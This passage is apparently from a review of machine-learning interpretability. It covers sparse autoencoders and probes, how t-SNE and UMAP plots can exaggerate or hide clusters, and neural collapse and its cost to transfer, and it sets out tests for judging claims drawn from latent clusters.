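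Probes on raw activations can also become more robust without readable units. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) explains that maximum-margin probes tend to rely on high-variance directions. Giving all directions equal variance before fitting the probe reduced its reliance on spurious cues on several benchmarks, and nobody had to identify the cues.

### Better dictionaries

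The negative results may reflect poor autoencoders rather than a flaw in the idea of sparse features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that raw probes have a limit of their own. They estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical activation has 4,096. The two estimates are rough because they come from scaling formulas.

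They then tested new combinations of concepts in artificial data. In the simplest case, concept 1 appears with concept 2 in training, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 appear together only at test time. The usual encoder computes z in one pass, but they instead searched for the best sparse code for each input separately. With the true dictionary, this search reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. With a dictionary learned by a classical method, it reached 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe when there were many more. Using the search with an ordinary autoencoder's dictionary did not help much, so the main problem was the dictionary.

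On real text, the gain was much smaller. Across eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, raw activations 95.6% and an ordinary sparse autoencoder 94.6%. Training and test texts came from the same distribution, so the advantage on new combinations has been shown only on artificial data.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues instead changed the training text, replacing 30% of the tokens with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. This improved sparse probes on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets by 1.5 points for one language model and 2.4 for another, but raw probes were still better. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reports new autoencoders that clearly beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets, consistent with the original finding that sparse features offer little advantage there.

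Sparse probes do worse on average, but not in every setting. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined probes that predict whether a question is answerable. Probes on raw activations were better within a dataset, but both kinds had mixed results on new datasets. The most favourable result comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which tested probes that detect personal information in text. Probes on sparse features generalised from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did. However, this is a company's report on its own product, and it covers a single task.

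### Finding patterns nobody specified

A probe needs labels for a concept someone has already thought of. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern such known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding unknown concepts. A health researcher might use them to find which features of patients' records predict an illness, and an auditor might use them to look for unexpected causes of bias.

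The question marks, the full stops and the mislabelled sentences are all discoveries of this kind. But Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression probes could also detect the full stops and the labelling errors. They found the full stops by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly. Sparse features still have a practical advantage, because a dictionary lists many candidates separately, often with descriptions already attached, while a probe gives a single direction that may mix several cues.

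## How t-SNE and UMAP plots can show clusters that the data lack

To find structure in a latent space without specifying it in advance, people often plot the latents in two dimensions and look for clusters. The usual tools are t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, and UMAP, a similar method from 2018. Groups that are far apart in the original space usually appear as separate clusters, but groups that barely differ can produce the same plot. With poor settings, t-SNE also breaks unclustered data into small clusters. Clear clusters in a plot are a reason to look for clusters in the original space, but a poor measure of how distinct those clusters are. Even real clusters don't necessarily mean that the latents generalise.

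### How t-SNE arranges the points

t-SNE takes n points, such as latents with hundreds of coordinates, and looks for positions in the plane that give each point roughly the same neighbours. It first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For a point xᵢ, the probability of choosing xⱼ as its neighbour is

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except xᵢ. The width σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Users set it indirectly through the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. A point that divides its probability evenly among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. t-SNE adjusts each σᵢ until every point has the chosen perplexity, so the widths are small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. It then combines the two directions into one number per pair:

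pᵢⱼ = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2n

For positions yᵢ and yⱼ in the plane, t-SNE uses a different similarity, qᵢⱼ, which is proportional to

1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

and adds up to 1 over all pairs. This function has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly at large distances. Two points must be about 10 units apart before it drops to a hundredth of its maximum. With the bell curve exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), which t-SNE's predecessor used, 2.1 units would be enough. The heavy tail makes room for moderately distant points that would otherwise crowd together, but it also turns modest differences into wide gaps.

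Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

loss = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this loss, so separating neighbours raises the loss more than putting unrelated points together does. Gradient descent pulls a pair together if its p exceeds its q and pushes it apart otherwise. During the first few hundred steps, standard software multiplies every p by about 12. This "early exaggeration" gathers the points into tight groups that can still move around each other. The loss has many local minima, so the final plot depends on the starting positions.

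Like t-SNE, UMAP builds a weighted graph of neighbours and then balances attraction against repulsion. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that UMAP differs mainly in its stronger attraction, which makes clusters more compact.

### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Adding a constant C to the squared distance between every pair of distinct points multiplies the numerator of p(j | i) and every term in its denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. The probabilities stay the same for any width σᵢ, so the widths that t-SNE selects are also unchanged.

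Two example datasets each contain two groups of 20 points. In the first, the squared distance between points is 1 within a group and 4 between groups. The second adds 1,000 to each squared distance. The table also gives the silhouette score, a common measure of cluster strength. For each point, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its own group and b is the average distance to points in the nearest other group. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

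| | Original distances | With 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within and between groups | 1 and 4 | 1,001 and 1,004 |
| Actual distance within and between groups | 1.00 and 2.00 | 31.64 and 31.69 |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.0015 |
| Neighbour probability, same group (σ = 1) | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Neighbour probability, other group (σ = 1) | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |

A width of 1 corresponds to a perplexity of about 31 here, a typical setting. Both datasets have the same best possible plot, in which each group is a single dot and the dots are 1.87 units apart. The loss is then zero because q equals p for every pair. This plot has a silhouette score of 1, although distances between groups in the second dataset are only about 0.15% longer than distances within groups.

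Data like these are easy to construct by giving each point its own coordinate, which is √500 ≈ 22.4 for that point and zero for all others. Any two points then differ in two of these coordinates, which adds 500 + 500 = 1,000 to their squared distance.

Random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect. If each of 10,000 extra coordinates contains independent noise with variance 0.005, the noise adds about 100 to every squared distance, give or take 1.4. Squared distances of 1 and 4 become roughly 101 and 104, and t-SNE can still distinguish the groups.

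Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) confirm and generalise this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They prove that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, there is another whose score is any chosen fraction of the original's, however small, and that t-SNE can settle on exactly the same plots for both at every perplexity. They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The clusters in the impostor data were much weaker, but its t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original's. Its UMAP plot also looked broadly like the original's, though the clusters were in different positions.

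Many users run principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, before t-SNE. The invariance is then no longer exact, but in tests on two Gaussian groups, Bergam and colleagues still found that data with very different cluster strengths produced similar plots.

The impostor still has groups in a sense. Adding a constant to the distances doesn't change their order, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. In the example with private coordinates, the groups also differ cleanly along the original coordinates. The plot correctly shows that the groups are distinguishable, but it misleads about how far apart they are. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this distortion can be useful, since it filters out high-dimensional noise that would hide real groups.

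When all distances are nearly equal, tiny differences can determine whether the plot shows groups at all. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Different changes produced completely different t-SNE plots. They chose the changes deliberately, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

### False clusters without an impostor

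t-SNE can also show misleading clusters in ordinary data. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians. With a perplexity of 50, t-SNE pushed points from the overlap towards one cluster or the other. With a perplexity of 5, it broke the data into many small clusters in arbitrary places.

To find out why, they added one extra point and moved it in a straight line from the centre of one Gaussian to the centre of the other, keeping the rest of the plot fixed. Between 47% and 48% of the way along, the position that minimised the loss jumped from one cluster to the other. The loss had two minima, and moving the point slightly changed which one was lower. A point near the middle can therefore look as if it clearly belongs to one cluster. With a low perplexity, the loss had many small local minima,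 and points that got stuck in them formed the false clusters.

The same problem affected latents from an image classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues used it to encode CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of textures. In the t-SNE plot, some textures appeared inside compact clusters of deer, trucks or automobiles, although in the original latent space they resembled both the CIFAR-10 images and other textures. Someone using the plot to check for unfamiliar inputs would have missed these textures.

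De Bodt and colleagues note that in plots of human genetic data, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one ancestry cluster instead of between two. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes criticism of a UMAP plot from a study that aims to sequence the genomes of a million people in the United States. The plot coloured genomes by self-reported race, and its seemingly well-defined clusters were an artefact of UMAP.

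Early exaggeration can create false clusters too. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) explains that this stage has to stop early enough if the data are only weakly clustered.

### Missed clusters and outliers

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE drew as two clear clusters. They then added a single point at the mean of the data, and the clusters disappeared.

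This happens because, in a high-dimensional space, the mean is usually closer to each data point than the other data points are. If each of 2,000 coordinates has variance 1, two points from the same Gaussian are typically √4,000 ≈ 63 units apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 units from the centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most others, and t-SNE assigns it much of the probability that would otherwise go to points in their own group. UMAP was less sensitive to a single such point, though several could still change its clusters considerably.

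Bergam and colleagues also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had encoded as lists of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points between the groups roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a similar drop, because t-SNE placed them among the other points.

Their theorem on outliers explains this. They measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the greatest distance among those others (or by 1, if that distance is smaller than 1). For a large dataset, this value cannot be much above 3.27 in any plot that t-SNE converges to, however remote the outlier is in the original data. This is because a point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 even if all its neighbours are far away, so the other points always pull it back. In practice, the value rarely exceeded 0.2. In a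 sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate.

Expected clusters may be missing from a plot because of the data, the settings or the drawing stage. To narrow down the cause, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) propose in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* to inspect the neighbour graph before t-SNE or UMAP draws the plot. Precision measures how much of a point's neighbour weight goes to points with the same label, and recall measures how many of the points with that label it connects to. If the graph does not reflect the labels at any setting, the plot won't either. If the graph does reflect them but the clusters are still missing, the problem arose at the drawing stage.

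### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

The theory is more favourable when the data really do contain strong clusters. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, call a cluster visible if its points are at most half as far from each other in the plot as from points outside it. They prove that t-SNE with early exaggeration makes every cluster visible, with high probability, under these conditions:

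- Distances within each cluster are concentrated around a single value.
- Squared distances between clusters exceed that value by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.
- No cluster is much smaller than the average.

For the guarantee to hold for round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, although each cluster has a radius of about d^(1/2). With 10,000 dimensions, the separation is 10 and the radius is 100. Even if the centres were 50 apart, typical distances between clusters would be only 6% longer than those within them. The guarantee therefore covers clusters that look weak when judged by distances, and that same weakness lets t-SNE exaggerate them.

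Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast during early exaggeration until it reaches a small size. They could not guarantee that different clusters stay apart, but with a random start, two clusters are very unlikely to end up with the same centre. They concluded that the plot shows as many clusters as the data contain, provided the data are known to be clustered and the settings are suitable. Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster by its neighbour probabilities, which an added constant doesn't change, so their result is consistent with the impostor datasets.

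Both guarantees concern the early stage of the algorithm, and Arora and colleagues' proof uses an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) instead study the plot with the lowest possible loss. If the data points are equidistant, this plot puts them all in the same place. For many random points on a high-dimensional sphere, it puts almost all of them in a tiny area. In their experiments, plots changed considerably after early exaggeration ended, so a result about that stage may not apply to the finished plot.

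### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists often use these plots to study the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Chari and Pachter (2023) criticised the practice in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data, using a measure that is 0 for identical lists and 1 for no overlap. The average was consistently above 0.7, a value at which the two lists share only about 14 of their 30 cells.

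Larger-scale relationships were also unreliable. When the researchers ranked cell types by their distance from each other, the correlation between the plot and the original data was at most 0.4. Among groups of cells that were almost equidistant in the original data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew 4- to 200-fold in the plot. The researchers calculated that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions in the worst case, though data with simple structure could need far fewer.

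Chari and Pachter then trained an autoencoder to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant plot preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, on two measures. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. When Lause and colleagues predicted a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot, they were right over 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% with the elephant or a two-dimensional PCA plot. t-SNE and UMAP also kept 15% to 40% of the original neighbours, while the other two kept less than 5%. The cell types came from earlier cluster analyses,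 which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

Both sides find that the plots lose most exact neighbours, and both advise against measuring anything in them. Lause and colleagues show that the replacement neighbours usually belong to the same cell type, so the plots are far from arbitrary. They also found much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the original data, and took this as a sign that noise in many dimensions obscures the original distances. The added-constant example supports that reading, but it also means that readers can't judge from the gaps in the plot how separate the cell types were in the original data.

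De Bodt and colleagues defend the plots as tools for exploration and compare them to a microscope. Their own plots revealed clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and incorrect labels, which can be found without accurate distances. They recommend comparing several methods and settings, reporting those settings, and leaving out axis ticks, which suggest that distances are meaningful. They also advise against running further analyses on the two-dimensional positions, and say that any pattern in a plot needs an independent test.

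### Checks to ask for

A reader can ask for plots from several random seeds and perplexities. Comparing them exposes the small islands that appear at low perplexity and accidents of the starting positions, such as the breaks and tangles that Linderman and Steinerberger saw when t-SNE plotted points from a simple line. But agreement between plots doesn't prove that the clusters are real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* reports that on some datasets the plots are extremely stable even though they overfit noise. Adding a constant to all the squared distances between points also leaves a t-SNE plot unchanged at any perplexity, so two datasets with very different cluster strengths can produce the same plots and both pass this check.

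A linear projection such as PCA cannot exaggerate a gap, because projecting points at right angles onto a plane never moves them further apart. It also tends to keep outliers visible. But two directions may be too few to show real clusters. Coda and colleagues generated ten well-separated, equally spaced clusters in ten dimensions, and the clusters overlapped heavily in the PCA plot. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia, encoded by a language model. The first two PCA directions captured only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur, whereas t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics.

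Neighbour preservation measures the share of each point's original neighbours that remain its neighbours in the plot. It can reveal misplaced points but not exaggerated gaps, because adding a constant to the distances leaves the order of neighbours unchanged. An average score can also hide instability. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), t-SNE and UMAP had similar average scores on a related measure across resampled versions of a dataset, but distances in the UMAP plots varied much more. There is also no clear threshold for a good score, because the best achievable score on a given dataset is usually unknown.

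The most direct test of cluster strength is a measure such as the silhouette score, computed in the original space. In the example with two groups, the scores of 0.50 and 0.0015 are easy to tell apart. But a low score doesn't prove that there are no groups, since noise in thousands of irrelevant coordinates can bring the score of real groups close to zero. The result also depends on where the group labels came from. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same neighbour graph to find clusters and to draw the plot, so the clusters and the plot tend to agree even if the graph is misleading. Labels from an independent source avoid this circularity. In one of their datasets, for example, genetic barcodes recorded which of 96 drug combinations each cell had received.

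## What real clusters do and do not show

Some clusters exist in the full latent space and not only in a plot, but even these don't show that a network represents its inputs in terms people would recognise, or that it uses the distinctions between them. They are also weak evidence of generalisation. Image classifiers that separate their training classes more sharply have often had latents that work less well for new classes. A description of a network based on its clusters can also match its behaviour on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. Better evidence comes from comparing the network with simple baselines, testing on withheld data and changing the latents directly.

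### Where clusters come from

The last layer of an image classifier usually computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the latents. This works only if flat boundaries can separate the classes, so training on labels pushes the latents for cats and dogs apart. A plot of the latents coloured by the same labels mostly shows that training succeeded. It would look much the same if the network recognised cats by the sofas behind them rather than by their ears.

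Other data cluster before any training. In MNIST, each handwritten digit is a list of 784 pixel values, and two 1s usually share many more dark pixels than a 1 and a 0 do. Labelling each test digit by its nearest neighbours in raw pixel space is right about 97% of the time. Van der Maaten and Hinton's original t-SNE plot, made from these pixels after PCA and without a trained encoder, showed mostly separate digit clusters. An autoencoder whose latents cluster by digit may therefore only have preserved clusters that were already in the pixels.

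Colouring the points by one label can also hide other information they encode. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) plotted latents from a small transformer trained on sequences of brackets. The main directions encoded each bracket's position. Recolouring the same points showed that these directions also encoded the bracket's type, which a known hand-written algorithm for that step doesn't need.

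How pictures cluster depends on the encoder's training objective as well as on the pictures. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) compares encoders on PACS, a dataset of objects in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. It scores how well clusters match object classes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A ResNet-50 trained to classify objects scored 0.29, and an image generator's latents scored 0.08.

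Finally, a network's clusters may reflect distinctions that its task does not require. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a classifier on the five labels. Clustering its latents still recovered the original ten classes.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described an extreme form of clustering. They kept training image classifiers after the networks had learned to classify almost every training image correctly. Four changes followed:

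- The latents of each class shrank towards their mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The weights of the last layer lined up with these means.
- The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

For C classes, the cosine of the angle between two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Papyan and colleagues found this pattern in three architectures on seven datasets. Test accuracy improved as the pattern emerged, and they listed better generalisation and interpretability among its benefits. But the timing alone can't show that the collapse caused the improvement.

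Later experiments make it doubtful that tight clusters cause generalisation. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the latents of CIFAR-10 training images collapsed but those of test images did not. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, rewarded a network for loose clusters. Its clusters loosened steadily during training, but its accuracy on held-out images stayed the same. Han and colleagues also found that clusters began to tighten during memorisation in arithmetic tasks where networks memorise the training examples long before they generalise.

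Complete collapse on new images would even be harmful for some purposes. Hui and colleagues imagine a network that sorts ten kinds of image into "animals" and "objects", with five kinds in each group. If every image lands on one of two points, a classifier that receives only these latents can name at most one kind per point, so it can't exceed 20% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network trained on five labels avoided this limit because its collapse was incomplete, and the small remaining differences still separated the classes.

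### Tighter classes, less useful features

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured this cost in realistic networks. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with nine loss functions, using eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes / average distance overall)

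where the distance between two latents is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. R² is 1 if every class is a single point and 0 if the classes are completely mixed. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the latents for eight other image collections. The table shows six of the losses and three of the collections.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Food | Car models | Pets |
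|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (standard) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the other collections was −0.93. Because the losses differ in many ways, Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 kept ImageNet accuracy between 77.5% and 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

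A plausible reason is that a network can shrink an ImageNet class such as "sports car" only by discarding differences between sports cars, and identifying car models requires those differences. The pet collection is an exception that fits this explanation, because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Slightly tighter classes helped there, and also when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the last layer on ImageNet itself with only 40,000 images.

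The harm was mostly limited to frozen networks. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the layers on each new collection, average accuracy ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4% across the nine losses. The losses had mainly changed the last few layers, which retraining alters substantially.

### Which classes form the clusters

Hui and colleagues found a similar drawback with full retraining. They trained networks on two broad groups of CIFAR-10 images, saved them at several stages, and retrained each saved version on the finer classes. The more collapsed networks were less accurate after retraining. However, collapse increases during training, so longer training could also explain the result.

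Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared two parts of the same network. A penalty kept the encoder's latents spread out, while a fixed stage after the encoder tightened the clusters. In a VGG17 network, probes for new classes had an average error of 41.9% on the encoder's latents and 66.4% on the tighter ones. The tighter latents were better for detecting unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the network wrongly accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones using the tighter latents and 88% using the encoder's.

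The encoder also comes earlier in the network, where latents may transfer better for other reasons. The whole method reduced the error on new classes from 49.5% for an ordinary VGG17 to 41.9%, but it barely changed the error of a small vision transformer. It also replaced batch normalisation, and a VGG17 version that kept batch normalisation had an error of 52.0%. The improvement therefore can't all be due to the penalty on tight clusters.

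Other researchers regard neural collapse as helpful. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that it carries over to classes absent from training, and that this explains why a few labels are enough to learn those classes. A follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), reports that training on more classes made new classes cluster more tightly and raised accuracy when few labels were available. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, notes that the theoretical guarantee requires many training classes with many examples each. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) describes neural collapse as a structure that can improve generalisation.

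Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which classes form clusters. If the classes of the new task form tight, separate clusters, a network can learn to distinguish them from a few labels. Tight clusters of the training classes don't guarantee this, and may form because the network has discarded details that the new task needs.

Even the new classes don't have to be compact in every direction. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, measure spread only along the line between two class centres:

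Ṽ = variance along the line / squared distance between the centres

Suppose two class centres are 4 units apart. Each class has a variance of 0.25 along the line between them and a variance of 1 in each of 100 other directions. Then Ṽ = 0.25/16 = 0.016. If the centres are known, the share of examples nearer the wrong centre is at most 4Ṽ, or about 6%. But the typical distance between examples from different classes (14.7) is only 4% longer than between examples from the same class (14.2), so a measure based on overall distances would show almost no clustering.

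Luthra and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on unlabelled images. During training, Ṽ fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13, while the overall spread within classes fell only modestly. Directions for independent factors, such as shape and colour, also became nearly perpendicular, which agrees with the geometry that Uselis and colleagues found in large vision models. Computing Ṽ requires labels for the new task, so measuring how tightly the training classes cluster cannot replace it.

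### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

People often use clusters or a few main directions to explain how a network works. Friedman and colleagues tested whether such explanations still hold on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

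Its attention layer does this by comparing a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by either keeping only the few directions with the most variation or replacing each vector with the nearest cluster centre. The clusters looked meaningful, since most contained brackets at similar depths. The researchers then ran the network with the simplified vectors and compared its predictions with the original's.

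With 4 of its 32 dimensions left, the simplified network agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original stayed nearly perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Clustering led to a similar gap. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. The strongest directions distinguished odd from even depths, and the simplification lost some of the finer differences between depths.

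A simplified version of a network can also make the original look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues let each position attend only to its best match, the simplified network behaved like the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer networks that predicted the next character of computer code. The networks had trained on Java, and the tests included JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap appeared after they reduced the keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 in an attention component that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. Among characters in repeated words that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified network agreed with it on 75% in Java but on as few as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no noticeable gap, perhaps because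 real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time. They chose the directions and clusters using familiar data, and including unfamiliar examples might narrow the gaps. Someone explaining a finished network may also have a dataset that lacks the inputs needed to reveal the missing detail.

### Stronger tests

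Four kinds of test give progressively stronger evidence than a cluster plot.

Repeating the analysis on raw inputs and on an untrained encoder can rule out that the clusters come from the data or the architecture alone. If the analysis uses a probe, random noise is a useful third baseline. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026), a nonlinear probe trained on noise reached an AUC of 0.689 and a linear probe reached 0.474, where chance is 0.5. With so few labelled images, we can learn little about the latents from a nonlinear probe's AUC of 0.7.

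**Control labels.** These help to rule out the possibility that the probe, rather than the encoder, did the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose training the same probe on labels with no real meaning. To test a probe for parts of speech, for example, one assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and uses it wherever the word appears. The probe's selectivity is

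accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still recommends this check, but low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 94% on real part-of-speech labels and 74% on random labels. Latents that identify each word contain enough information for a probe to learn any fixed labelling of words, so random labels don't completely isolate the probe's contribution.

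A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states of a language model help when copied into another run. States from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

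**Withheld values or combinations.** If neither the encoder nor the probe trained on certain combinations, success on them shows that the structure extends beyond familiar ones. The dSprites tests showed that latents can be well organized on the training data and still put new combinations in the wrong place. Withheld data can also test an explanation, as in the bracket experiments.

Changing a latent and checking a prediction about the output can rule out the possibility that the network encodes the information but doesn't use it. Friedman and colleagues cite an image generator in which switching a "tree" unit on or off added or removed trees. The prediction should come before the experiment and include what will stay the same. A large change can move the latent to a region that training never covered, where a strange output proves little.

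### Ten clean clusters

A hypothetical autoencoder compresses each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers, and a plot of these latents shows ten clean clusters, one per digit. Its developers claim that it has learned what each digit is, independently of handwriting style, and will therefore cope with unfamiliar handwriting. The latent space has only two dimensions, so the plot shows all of it without t-SNE or UMAP, which can distort clusters.

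| Test | How to apply it | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Cluster the raw pixels, their two main PCA directions and the output of an untrained encoder | One of these matches the digits about as well |
| Control labels | Assign each writer a random digit and train the same probe to predict it from that writer's images | The probe does nearly as well on new images as it does with real digits |
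| Withheld combinations | Retrain without left-slanting 7s, then encode some | They land among the 1s or between clusters |
| Intervention | Shift the latent of a thick, slanted 3 by the difference between the centres of the 3s and the 8s, then decode it | The result is not an 8, or is no longer thick and slanted |

The baselines are hard to beat because raw digit images already contain much of this structure. Beating them would show that training made the clusters clearer, but not that the code separates digit from style. Control labels would probably add little, since a simple probe on two numbers has limited capacity to memorise them.

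The left-slanting 7s directly test the claim about unfamiliar handwriting, but they cover only one kind. Success with them would not show that the autoencoder can handle photographed house numbers.

Drawing any 8 is too easy a test of the intervention, because the decoder was trained to draw 8s from that part of the latent space and should produce one whether or not the code separates digit from style. Keeping the thickness and slant is much harder, because two numbers have to encode the digit and every detail of its style. If the thick, slanted 3 becomes a thin, upright 8, the clusters are real, but the autoencoder has not learned the digit separately from the handwriting. If the 8 keeps the style, repeating the shift on the withheld 7s would show whether the separation extends to handwriting that was missing from training.
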